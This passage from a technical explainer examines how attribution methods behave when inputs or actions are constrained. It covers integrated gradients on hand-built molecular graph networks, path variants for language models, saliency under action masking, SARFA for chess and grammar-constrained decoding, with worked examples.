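It is hard to test whether real networks behave like this, because an odd score could mean either that the attribution method failed or that the network really uses the wrong atom. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by setting the weights of 14 message-passing networks by hand, so that each detects one *motif*, a particular arrangement of atoms. They checked every network on more than five million molecules without its motif, as well as on molecules with it, and found no errors. So if an attribution method ranks an atom outside the motif above one inside it, the method is at fault.

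In these networks, a message is the product of three terms, for the sending atom, the receiving atom and the bond. An atom with all-zero features can't send or receive messages, so zeroing it has the same effect as deleting it. This is about the best case for integrated gradients on a molecule, because the zero baseline represents the absence of atoms.

Matuszek and colleagues tested two versions of the *readout*, the final step that combines the atoms' vectors into one output: one that takes a maximum over atoms and one that keeps the output between 0 and 1. They also built a separate network to check whether a molecule contains both a bonded fluorine atom and a carbon–oxygen double bond, using a more conventional type of layer. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random atom in the motif outranks a random atom outside it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect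 ranking.

| Method | 14 networks, maximum readout | 14 networks, bounded readout | Conventional layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.708 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.649 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.656 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.788 |
| Input × gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.708 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.708 |
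| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values by revealing the features in random orders. SubgraphX, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer search for a small part of the graph that accounts for the output. Shapley value sampling and SubgraphX are slow, so they were run on at most 100 molecules with the motif per network, compared with up to 10,000 for the other methods.

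Integrated gradients perform best with the bounded readout. They ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 networks, and their worst average was 0.992. Gradient saliency fails completely here because the output is flat around every real molecule. Integrated gradients succeed because their path leaves the real molecule and crosses the region where the output changes, so the impossible inputs on the path are useful despite their risks.

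The 15 per cent of molecules that went wrong for one network show the risk. Its motif includes a nitrogen with two ethyl groups and a longer carbon chain attached. In one molecule, this nitrogen also carried a methyl group, which is not part of the motif, yet the methyl carbon scored higher than two atoms that are. Matuszek and colleagues traced the error through the network. One of its detectors responds to a nitrogen with at least four carbon neighbours. Partway along the path, the sender, the receiver and the bond are all at a fraction $\alpha$ of full strength, so each carbon's message is $\alpha^3$. The detector adds up the four messages and subtracts 3:

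$$C = \max(0,\ 4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

The methyl detector's activation stays at zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91, then rises to 0.54 at 0.96, 0.76 at 0.98 and 1 at the end. Later layers also have thresholds, so the output doesn't respond until $\alpha$ is about 0.96. From there, a little more methyl increases the detector's activation, which increases the activations in later layers and then the output. The methyl carbon's gradient spikes, peaking at about 0.98, and the integral adds this spike to the carbon's attribution.

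In a real molecule, the methyl group makes no difference to the prediction. The network has one branch for a nitrogen with three carbon neighbours and another for a nitrogen with four, and both lead to the correct output. When Matuszek and colleagues gradually faded in the methyl carbon, the output fell from 1 to 0 and then returned to 1. The methyl group therefore behaves much like $x_B$, changing the output only when it is partially present.

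A second network showed a similar error in 2 of 31 molecules, with attribution going to a ring carbon outside the motif. Fading that carbon alone did not change the prediction at any point. The carbon affected the output only when the other atoms were also slightly below full strength, as they are near the end of the straight-line path.

These errors are rare, but Matuszek and colleagues made them common by adding layers to a network. For a motif in which a carbon has one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom, the extra layers only check whether each atom has a neighbour. The checks always succeed in the molecules they tested, so the predictions stay the same, but the checks let nearby atoms contribute gradients along the path. The share of molecules with a perfect ranking fell from 100 per cent to 7.6 per cent. The average AUROC was still 0.97, so a high average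 does not rule out errors in most individual explanations.

Integrated gradients failed differently on the network with the conventional layer, where it didn't rank the atoms perfectly in any of 9,999 molecules. This network represents oxygen as a vector of zeros, the same as the baseline, so moving from the baseline to an oxygen atom changes nothing and the oxygen scores zero. The network's output also depends on fluorine having a neighbour, but not on which element the neighbour is. Fading out the neighbour's features leaves the bond in place, so the neighbour gets no credit either. Gradient saliency had the highest average here, although Matuszek and colleagues think its credit for oxygen was accidental.

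The results are good evidence that integrated gradients can work well on molecular graphs despite the impossible path, as long as the baseline really removes the atom. The method also helped Sundararajan and colleagues debug a trained chemistry network. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores although their neighbours differed, which led them to discover that the network wasn't combining information about atoms and pairs properly. But scores can help someone find a bug without being accurate for each atom.

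No one knows how often the path causes errors in trained networks, and Matuszek and colleagues are careful not to estimate it. Their motifs contain no rings, and they built the network with the 7.6 per cent result specifically to produce such errors. All their networks are classifiers, which never choose a next action.

### Averaging over real baselines

*Expected gradients* replace the single artificial baseline with many real examples. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define the score as

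$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

To estimate expected gradients, a program picks an example $x'$ from the dataset $D$, picks a random point on the line from that example to the input, computes one gradient there, and repeats. The scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the dataset. One motivation for the method was that integrated gradients with a black baseline always give black pixels in an image a score of zero.

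Expected gradients beat ordinary integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures using synthetic data with correlated features. The margins were small. On the first measure, for example, the results were 3.731 and 3.667.

Real baselines make both ends of each line valid, but the points between them can still be invalid. In the two-feature example, suppose the four possible molecules are equally common. The baseline (0, 0) gives scores of 2 and −1 as before, (0, 1) gives 1 and 0, and the other two give zero to both features. On average, $x_A$ scores 0.75 and $x_B$ scores −0.25. The correct values are 0.5 and 0, so averaging reduces the error but does not remove it.

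Integrated gradients subtracts the baseline from the input, which for molecules requires matching up their atoms. Benzene has six non-hydrogen atoms and diethyl ether has five, so their atoms can't be matched one to one. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists baselines for images, including a blurred copy of the input and random pixels. These need no matching because the baseline has the same pixel grid as the input, and molecules have no such grid.

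### Keeping the path near real tokens

Other variants change the path instead of the baseline. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, route it past the embeddings of real words. Starting from the word they want to explain, they:

1. find its nearest neighbours among the embeddings and choose one as the next stop;
2. shift any of that neighbour's numbers that fall outside the range between the word and the baseline, so that every number keeps moving towards the baseline;
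3. use the shifted point on the path, and repeat from the neighbour.

The shifted points lie near real words but usually not on them. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and one set of film reviews, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 on the straight line to 0.229. Hiding the fifth of the words that the shifted path ranked highest changed the log-odds by −1.222, compared with −0.950 for ordinary integrated gradients. A lower number means that the hidden words mattered more. Sanyal and Ren report better results than existing methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

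When Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline, ordinary integrated gradients did better on log-odds in all nine combinations. This reversal casts doubt on whether staying close to real words explained the earlier result. The question isn't settled, though, because Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, propose another path near real words and report gains on almost all their measures for sentiment and question answering.

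Keeping the path near real tokens also helps less with structured objects than with ordinary text, because validity rules apply to combinations of tokens. Every token in `if (b a a) {` is real, but the line doesn't parse. Fluorine is next to oxygen in the periodic table, but it can't replace the oxygen in diethyl ether because it can't form two bonds. Enguehard similarly objects that changing every word in a sentence at once can produce a sentence with a very different meaning.

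Enguehard's method, *sequential integrated gradients*, therefore moves one word at a time from the mask token to its actual value while keeping the rest of the sentence unchanged. It had the best log-odds in eight of the nine combinations. For BERT on long film reviews, it reached −2.12, compared with −1.58 for ordinary integrated gradients. The computation grows with the length of the text, and explaining 2,000 of these reviews took about five days on one graphics card. On short reviews, using 10 steps per word took about as much computation as ordinary integrated gradients with 250 steps, and still gave better results.

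The method is closer to occlusion than its name suggests. Enguehard shows that, before rescaling, the scores for all the numbers in one word's embedding add up to

$$F(x) - F(x \text{ with that word masked})$$

Apart from the error of using a limited number of steps, this is exactly what occlusion with a mask token measures, and occlusion needs no gradients and only one extra run per word. This equivalence also explains why the method gives 1 and 0 in the two-feature example. The good results therefore support occlusion with a substitute that appeared in the model's training inputs. They may be slightly inflated, since the tests also evaluate a method by hiding words.

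Moving one part at a time doesn't preserve completeness for the whole input. If a model outputs 1 only when both an opening and a closing bracket are present, removing either one lowers the output to 0, so each scores 1. The scores total 2, but removing both brackets lowers the output by only 1. The intermediate inputs also contain just one bracket, which is the same broken code that ordinary deletion produces.

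The papers that introduced these variants report tests on predictors, not on generators of molecules or programs. Erion and colleagues used images, gene expression, health records and synthetic data. The methods for text were tested on sentiment classifiers, and Sinha Roy and Kundu also tested theirs on question answering. Enguehard suggests extending the sequential method to models like GPT-2 by keeping the earlier tokens fixed and masking any later ones. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Enguehard recommends padding instead, which brings back the untrained baseline.

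## How does masking invalid actions change a saliency map?

Masking invalid actions can introduce error into a saliency map even when the input is a valid molecule or game position. The mask alters the generator's output before sampling, so the gradient depends on whether one takes it before or after the mask.

### How a mask works

*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) defines a mask as a function $m(s, a)$ that equals 1 if action $a$ is allowed in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The paper explains that a network has a fixed number of outputs, so it produces a logit for every action, allowed or not. The program replaces the logits of the forbidden actions with $-\infty$ and then applies the softmax. With three logits of 1 and the third action forbidden, the probabilities change from 1/3 each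 to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Grammar masks for language models apply the same procedure to tokens.

Huang and Ontañón replace the logits of invalid actions with $-10^8$ instead of $-\infty$, which makes no practical difference because a computer rounds the exponential of $-10^8$ to zero. In their example, four actions have logits of 1, and the agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Training then adjusts the logits along the gradient of that action's log-probability. Without a mask, the gradient is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25], which raises the first logit and lowers the others. If the third action is invalid, the gradient becomes [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]. The third entry is zero because the mask replaced that logit with a constant, so its original value no longer affects the result.

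These are training gradients. They show how to adjust the network's parameters, which in this example are the logits themselves. A saliency map keeps the parameters fixed and differentiates with respect to the input $x$. The chain rule connects the two:

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_0 \mid x)}{\partial x} = \sum_j \frac{\partial \log \pi(a_0 \mid x)}{\partial l_j}\,\frac{\partial l_j}{\partial x}$$

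A saliency map therefore combines the maps of the separate logits, weighted by the training gradient. The mask sets the weight of the third logit's map to 0.

### Subtracting the valid mass

Let $p_i$ be the probability of action $i$ before masking. The *valid mass* $Z$ is the total of these probabilities over the allowed actions. Masking divides the probability of each allowed action by $Z$, so the masked probability $q_i$ satisfies

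$$\log q_i = \log p_i - \log Z$$

If small changes to the input leave the set of allowed actions the same, the gradients follow the same rule:

$$\nabla_x \log q_i = \nabla_x \log p_i - \nabla_x \log Z$$

So the masked map is the unmasked map minus the map of the log valid mass.

Suppose a molecule builder can stop, add a carbon, or add a double bond that would break the valence rules. Its input consists of two features, $u$ and $w$, and the three logits are $u$, 0 and $w$. At $u = 0$ and $w = \ln 2$, the exponentials are 1, 1 and 2, so the unmasked probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The mask forbids the double bond, which leaves a valid mass of 1/2. The gradients are:

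| Explained quantity | Score of $u$ | Score of $w$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw logit of Stop | 1 | 0 |
| Unmasked log-probability of Stop | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Log valid mass | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Masked log-probability of Stop | 0.5 | 0 |

The masked builder stops half the time whatever the value of $w$. The unmasked map makes $w$ look like a reason not to stop, because raising $w$ to $\ln 6$ lowers the unmasked probability of Stop from 1/4 to 1/8.

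The map of the valid mass shows which features make the network more or less likely to follow the rules without the mask. It can still help a designer check whether the builder has learned valence, but it doesn't show a chemist why the builder stopped.

A little algebra gives the size of the difference between the two maps:

$$\nabla_x \log Z = (1 - Z)\,(g_{\text{valid}} - g_{\text{invalid}})$$

Here $g_{\text{valid}}$ is the probability-weighted average gradient of the valid actions' logits, and $g_{\text{invalid}}$ is the same average for the invalid actions. In the example, this gives half of (0.5, 0) − (0, 1), or (0.25, −0.5). The masked and unmasked maps match if the network gives almost all its probability to valid actions, or if the input affects valid and invalid logits equally.

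Masking with a large negative finite number instead of $-\infty$ can hide a mistake. If someone asks for the masked log-probability of the forbidden double bond, the program returns about $-10^8$ and a gradient of (−0.5, 0). This gradient comes entirely from the allowed actions, and $w$, the feature that raises the double bond's own logit, scores zero, but the result looks like an ordinary saliency map.

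### When the rules depend on the state

When a mask leaves only one action available, the saliency map for that action's masked probability is blank. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, where the mask allows only the action of doing nothing while the player is asleep. The masked probability of that action is 1 for every such input, so the gradient is zero. Stappert and colleagues also use masks to impose actions that people have proved to be optimal, and these masks produce blank maps too.

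When only one action is valid, the masked map is blank, which is accurate because the network had no influence on the choice. The unmasked map usually isn't blank, but it can't explain the choice either. It describes only how well the network follows the rules, because the action's unmasked probability is the total probability the network gives to valid actions.

Maps also fade when a choice is nearly forced, because the gradient of $\log q_i$ contains a factor of $1 - q_i$. If an action has a masked probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01. Craftax usually allows five to eight actions, depending on the state. A faint map at one step and a strong one at the next may therefore differ only because the other valid actions had more probability at the second step. Summing the maps over a trajectory gives the most weight to the steps where the model was least certain.

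A feature that determines whether an action is valid may get no credit in a saliency map. In Craftax, a player can descend to the next floor only when standing on a ladder and after killing at least eight monsters. Suppose the probability of descending, after masking, is 0.9 with eight kills and 0 with seven. The number of kills still gets credit only if it affects the logits, because the mask lies outside the network and the program treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Differentiating the rule wouldn't help, because its derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold.

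Occlusion can detect such a feature only if the program recomputes the mask after each removal, which tests the network and the rules together. Keeping the original mask tests only the network. Either choice can be reasonable, so a study should state which one it uses. If the removal makes the explained action invalid, its log-probability falls to $-\infty$, so the change in probability is a more useful measure.

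The same gap appears when masks contain human judgement. Stappert and colleagues give the example of a stock manager who knows that producing more than twice the previous period's demand is wasteful. If a mask enforces this limit, demand was 40 and the policy produces 80, the limit may be the whole reason, but the saliency map doesn't show that the previous demand set it. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) uses masks to simulate machine breakdowns in a factory. If a breakdown is not among the network's inputs, attribution to inputs cannot include it. A log of which rule removed which action would provide the missing part of the explanation.

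Masking can also break integrated gradients, which need the explained quantity to be finite at the baseline and to change smoothly along the path. If Stop is invalid at the baseline, its masked log-probability there is $-\infty$, so no finite scores can satisfy completeness. If the mask uses $-10^8$ instead, the scores should add up to about $10^8$, but their sum is far from that because the gradients don't capture the jump where Stop becomes valid.

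Completeness can fail even if the explained action is valid throughout. Suppose three actions have logits of 0 for every input. All three are valid at the baseline, but the third is invalid at the actual input. The first action's log-probability rises by about 0.41, from $\ln(1/3)$ to $\ln(1/2)$. Every gradient along the path is zero, so the scores sum to zero instead of 0.41, no matter how many steps are used.

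One way to restore completeness is to apply the actual state's mask along the whole path. But then, even at the baseline, the network chooses from the actions that are valid in the actual state. If the baseline is a molecule of featureless atoms, there may be no better mask, since valence rules don't cover atoms without an element.

### Comparing two valid actions

The chemist in the first example wanted to know why the model stopped and did not carry out one more reaction. An answer to this kind of question is a *contrastive explanation*, which scores the input by how much it favours one option over another. A natural explained quantity is the *log-odds* of the two actions. If both are valid, then

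$$\log \frac{q_i}{q_k} = \log \frac{p_i}{p_k} = l_i - l_k$$

The valid mass cancels, so the mask has no effect on the result. All the other actions drop out as well.

In the softmax example at the start, a change to the molecule raised the logit for adding a carbon from 1 to 2, while the logit for Stop stayed at 2. The log-odds of stopping versus adding a carbon reflect this change by falling from 1 to 0, which means the odds fall from about 2.7:1 to 1:1. This result doesn't depend on the logit for adding oxygen or on whether the mask allows oxygen.

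Log-odds also avoid a weakness of raw logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model's behaviour does not determine that amount. If the logits in the three-action example were $u + w$, $w$ and $2w$, the builder would behave as before, but $w$ would score 1 in the raw-logit map of Stop. $w$ scores 0 in both versions when the map uses the log-odds of stopping over adding a carbon.

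For a perfectly trained GFlowNet, the log-odds of choosing Stop over a particular reaction are the log of the molecule's reward minus the log of the flow through that reaction. Attributing the two terms separately distinguishes two reasons for stopping, a high reward and a low flow, that a score for the probability of Stop combines.

The masked map is in fact an average of contrastive maps:

$$\nabla_x \log q_i = \sum_{k\ \text{valid}} q_k\,\nabla_x (l_i - l_k)$$

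In the three-action example, Stop and adding a carbon each have probability 1/2 after masking. The contrast of Stop with itself is zero, and its contrast with adding a carbon is (1, 0), so the average is (0.5, 0), as before. A forced move gives a blank map because the only contrast left is between the action and itself, which is zero.

The disadvantage of log-odds is that someone has to choose the alternative, and different alternatives can give very different maps. The difference between two logits remains finite even where one of the actions is invalid, which makes integrated gradients well-defined again but doesn't make the inputs along the path more realistic. If the alternative is invalid at the actual input, the explanation involves a comparison with an action that the generator could not have selected.

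### What masked training leaves in the network

The logits also depend on whether training used a mask. If an action is invalid in some state, masked training gives its logit a gradient of zero there, so training in that state doesn't correct the logit. Suppose the double bond's logit were $\ln 4 - w$ instead of $w$. At $w = \ln 2$ it would have the same value, and the masked builder would behave identically wherever the bond is invalid. But $w$ would score +0.5 in the unmasked map of Stop instead of −0.5. In a real network, states share parameters, so training in states where an action is valid also influences its logit elsewhere, by an amount that has to be measured.

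Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask, then tested them without it. The agents harvested resources in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. Each action had eight parts, and the mask covered only the two that select which unit to command and which unit to attack. The table gives the average return, or total reward, over four training runs.

| Map size | With the mask | Mask removed after training |
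| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the largest game map, the agents without a mask chose an invalid unit to command about 150 times per game, out of at most 200 steps. This suggests a valid mass of roughly a quarter for that part of the action. Random choice would pick a valid unit only about 0.35 per cent of the time, so the network had learned a good deal about which units were valid. But it still gave most of its unmasked probability to invalid units, so the unmasked and masked saliency maps could differ substantially.

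Training without a mask has a serious drawback of its own, which Zabounidis and colleagues call *valid action suppression*. Early in a game of Craftax, descending is almost always invalid, so training lowers its logit. Because states share parameters, the logit also falls in states with a ladder, which the agent has not yet reached. For a simplified policy with $n$ initially equally likely actions, they prove that

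$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $s^*$ is an unvisited state in which action $a$ is valid, and $K_T$ is the total amount by which the first $T$ updates have lowered its logit there. The proof assumes that each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the features of $s^*$ resemble those of the visited states. In Craftax, the probability of descending where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of unmasked training. With a mask, it stayed at about 0.5 or higher.

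Masking prevents the suppression, but it also removes a training signal for distinguishing states where an action is valid from states where it is not. Zabounidis and colleagues correlated the network's internal features between the two kinds of state and found that the correlation stayed between about 0.8 and 1 with masked training. When they also trained the network to predict which actions were valid, it fell to about 0.4. In a separate comparison, for descending early in training, the difference was smaller. The correlation was 0.75–0.85 without the prediction task and 0.65–0.7 with it. In that comparison, the network trained only with a mask gave descending a probability of 0.3–0.5 in states where it was invalid, so the valid mass in those states was at most about 0.5–0.7.

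The same paper reports that agents trained only with a mask fell to a return of −0.9 when predicted masks replaced the true ones. These agents had no trained validity predictor to supply the masks, so the drop is weak evidence of what the policy had learned. The µRTS results are a fairer test of removing the mask.

Neither paper computes saliency maps, so the consequences for attribution are an inference. If the network's features hardly change when a ladder appears, the raw logit of descending may hardly change either. A saliency map of that logit would assign the ladder little importance, although the player can't descend without it. The map would describe the network correctly but be a poor guide to why the player descended. A high correlation doesn't prove this, since a few features could still detect the ladder and the logit could depend mainly on those.

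If a network is trained to predict which actions are valid, its predictions can also be explained with saliency maps. Zabounidis and colleagues trained one that was 99 per cent accurate, and they suggest that people inspect its predictions for errors. A saliency map of its prediction of whether descending is valid could show whether the network relies on the ladder, the number of kills or something else correlated with them. The map would still explain only the network's estimate of the rule, which could differ from the real mask.

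Other training methods do correct invalid logits. Huang and Ontañón tried sampling actions with the mask while computing the training gradient without it. In their four-action example, this means using −0.25 for the invalid logit instead of 0, so a good reward for a valid action lowers the invalid one. The agents reached similar or higher returns on most maps, but on the largest map they needed 49 per cent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18 per cent for ordinary masking. Lassoued and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the training loss:

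$$L_{\text{inv}} = \lambda \sum_{a\ \text{invalid}} \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is $1 - Z$, so the penalty pushes the valid mass towards 1. If it succeeded, the unmasked and masked maps should become more alike. Their experiments compare training with and without a mask, and don't isolate the effect of the penalty. Anyone choosing which quantity to explain therefore needs to know how the generator was trained as well as how it samples.

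### SARFA: removing chess pieces

Gradients can't be used on every system that chooses among valid moves. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, isn't fully differentiable. The piece-removal method of Puri and colleagues, called SARFA (short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), needs only the engine's evaluation of each move. It starts from the *Q-value* $Q(s, a)$, the expected future reward of making move $a$ in position $s$. For the chosen move $\hat a$, SARFA computes

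$$P_s = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}} \qquad\qquad \Delta p = P_s - P_{s'}$$

where $b$ runs over the available moves and $s'$ is the position without the piece. If removing the piece makes every move worse by the same amount, $\Delta p$ is zero. This is the *specific* part of the method. An earlier method used the drop in the chosen move's own Q-value, which gave high scores to pieces such as the queen even when they had nothing to do with the move.

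The *relevant* part is meant to discount pieces that mainly affect other moves. SARFA applies a softmax to all the moves except $\hat a$, before and after the removal, and measures how far apart the two distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when they are identical. The final score $S$ is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

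To see how the formula behaves, suppose there are three moves, the first is chosen, and the exponentials of their Q-values are 2, 1 and 1.

| Role of the removed piece | Exponentials afterwards | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supports the chosen move | 1, 1, 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Helps every move equally | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes the second move worse | 2, 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

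The second piece correctly scores zero. The third only holds back another move, so it should score low, but it gets the highest score. The discount lowers its score only from 0.50 to 0.46. The scores also depend on the units of the Q-values, because the softmax gives different results for values in pawns and values in hundredths of a pawn.

SARFA avoids some of the problems with masks by considering only moves that are legal both before and after a piece is removed. Both softmaxes then cover the same moves, so a move that becomes legal or illegal can't distort the comparison. But this also means that a piece's saliency doesn't reflect its effect on which other moves are legal. If a pawn's only role is to block a rook, removing it opens up new rook moves, but SARFA leaves them out.

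The formulas with this restriction also don't define $P_{s'}$ when the explained move itself becomes illegal, as happens when the piece that makes it is removed. But in one of the paper's examples, where White sacrifices the queen, the map highlights the queen, so the software must assign it some value. Black's reply in that example is forced, and if it is the only legal move, $\Delta p$ is zero for every piece and there are no other moves from which to compute $K$.

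To test whether the maps help people, Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. Players solved 72.41 per cent of the puzzles when they saw a SARFA map and 56.67 per cent with no map. With maps from two earlier methods, they solved 40.84 and 24.60 per cent. The paper's text describes the worst of these as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its own figures. Players averaged 67 seconds per puzzle with SARFA and 78 seconds without a map.

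If the 600 attempts were divided evenly among the four conditions, each percentage is based on about 150 attempts. The advantage over no map is probably more than chance, although the paper gives no margins of error. A map of the correct move is also a hint, because it highlights the pieces involved in the solution. The study therefore shows that SARFA gives better hints than the earlier methods, but it is weaker evidence that SARFA identifies what the engine's choice depended on. Because Stockfish evaluates only legal moves, it has no invalid logits to mask, so the results don't show whether a masked or an unmasked map of a neural network would help people more.

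## Under a grammar constraint, which probability should be explained?

Software that reads a language model's output often needs it in a strict format, such as JSON or SQL. *Grammar-constrained decoding* enforces the format with a grammar, a set of rules that defines which complete texts are valid. For each new token, a parser processes the text so far and lists every token that could still lead to a valid complete text. The system masks all the others, much as a molecule builder masks actions that break valence. It then renormalises the remaining probabilities to sum to one and picks the next token from them.

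The mask allows the token that ends the text only if the text is already complete. A model's tokens are often pieces of the words in the grammar, so the parser must also track half-finished words. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small language for operations on binary numbers. After the characters `bv`, three operators are still possible, `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`, so the mask allows tokens that continue one of them and blocks tokens such as `x`.

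Many grammars can usually describe the same set of valid texts. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that grammars that accept the same texts produce the same mask. An attribution therefore depends only on which texts the grammar accepts, not on how its rules are written.

Each token in the output has at least three numbers that could be explained. The first is the network's own score before masking, either a raw logit or an *unconstrained* log-probability. The second is the *locally constrained* probability, obtained by masking and renormalising at each step. The third is the *globally conditioned* probability, obtained by removing invalid outputs from the model's distribution over complete outputs and renormalising once. It is the share of probability, among valid outputs that begin with the text so far, that belongs to those continuing with the token.

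### Masking at each step differs from conditioning

The last two sound alike but can differ even in very small examples. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes three bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, under a rule that exactly one bit must be 1.

| Output | No mask | Masked at each step | Conditioned on validity |
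| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Both values are allowed for the first bit, so the mask has no effect there and the model writes 1 with probability 1/2. The only valid output that starts with 1 is 100, so it gets all of that probability, and the two outputs that start with 0 share the other 1/2. Without the mask, the model gives all three outputs the same probability, and conditioning on the grammar keeps them equal.

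The gap is larger if one token leaves far fewer options than another. Özgü and colleagues use a five-bit version in which the output is either 00000 or a 1 followed by any four bits. Each of the 17 valid outputs should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. They adapted the example from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) by Park, Wang and colleagues, which later papers cite for the problem. That paper's remedy, ASAp, records dead ends reached during sampling and steers later samples away from them.

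Alpay and Senturk give the exact correction. Let $p(v \mid s)$ be the unconstrained probability of token $v$ after the text $s$, and let $h(s)$ be the probability that the model would finish with a valid output if it continued from $s$ without a mask. The globally conditioned probability is then

$$g(v \mid s) = p(v \mid s)\,\frac{h(sv)}{h(s)}$$

where $sv$ is the text with the token added. In the three-bit example, three of the eight possible outputs are valid, so $h$ is 3/8 at the start. After a first bit of 1, only one of the four continuations is valid, so $h$ is 1/4. The corrected probability of starting with 1 is 1/2 × (1/4)/(3/8), or 1/3.

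Masking and conditioning therefore agree at a step only if every permitted token leaves the same chance of ending in a valid output. In an example from the same paper, the only valid outputs are `a` and `ba`. The model starts with `b` 40 per cent of the time, but then writes another `b` 99 per cent of the time, which the rule forbids. The masked model still starts with `b` 40 per cent of the time, whereas conditioning on validity would reduce this to 6.25 per cent.

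Alpay and Senturk also show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions at one step is at most the logarithm of $h_{\max}/h_{\min}$, the ratio between the highest and lowest chances of a valid finish among the permitted tokens. Here the chances are 0.1 after `a` and 0.01 after `b`, so the bound is 2.3, while the actual divergence is about 0.47. The bound can therefore rule out a large distortion but can't show that one occurred.

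### What each quantity gives credit for

As the previous section showed for masked actions, the local log-probability is the unconstrained one minus the log of the valid mass $Z(s)$, the total probability of the permitted tokens. Taking logarithms of the exact correction gives the global version, so the two are

$$\log q(v \mid s) = \log p(v \mid s) - \log Z(s)$$

$$\log g(v \mid s) = \log p(v \mid s) + \log h(sv) - \log h(s)$$

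Gradients and occlusion scores follow the same sums. A local attribution subtracts an input's effect on the valid mass at this step. A global attribution adds the input's effect on how much the token improves the chance of a valid finish. That chance can depend on text the model has not written yet.

Suppose a user writes "Reply in JSON. Postcodes have five digits. Where is the Louvre?" The grammar accepts an object with one field, which is either `city`, with any text as its value, or `postcode`, with exactly five digits. The system returns `{"postcode": "75001"}`. To keep the arithmetic short, treat the opening brace, the field name and the value as one token each, and suppose that the model always closes the object correctly. Its unconstrained probabilities are:

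| Step | Permitted tokens | Forbidden tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening brace | `{` 0.8 | everything else 0.2 |
| Field name | `postcode` 0.5, `city` 0.3 | other names 0.2 |
| Value after `postcode` | `75001` 0.6, other five-digit values 0.2 | everything else, such as `75001 Paris`, 0.2 |

Now change the prompt in three ways, one at a time:

- Removing "Reply in JSON." lowers the probability of the brace to 0.02.
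- Removing the sentence about postcodes makes the model add the city's name more often, so `75001` falls to 0.15 and the other five-digit values to 0.05.
- Replacing "the Louvre" with "it" lowers `75001` to 0.06 and raises the other five-digit values to 0.74.

Assume that nothing else changes. The table shows how much each token's log-probability falls. All combinations that it leaves out score zero.

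| Output token | Part of the prompt | Unconstrained | Local | Global |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `{` | "Reply in JSON." | 3.69 | 0 | 0 |
| `postcode` | "Postcodes have five digits." | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| `75001` | "Postcodes have five digits." | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| `75001` | "the Louvre" | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The brace is a forced token, so its local and global probabilities are 1 whatever the prompt contains. Only the unconstrained score shows that the model would rarely have written the brace without the request for JSON. "The Louvre" gets the same score for the value in every column because it shifts probability from one permitted value to another and leaves the valid mass at 0.8.

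The global score differs from the other two on the field name. The sentence about postcodes doesn't affect how often the model writes `postcode`, so the unconstrained and local scores are zero. But it raises the probability of a valid value after `postcode` from 0.2 to 0.8. A larger share of the valid outputs therefore use that field, and its global probability rises from 0.25 to 0.57.

All the local scores for that sentence are zero. This is correct for the system as deployed, because with local masking it would return this exact output just as often if the user left the sentence out.

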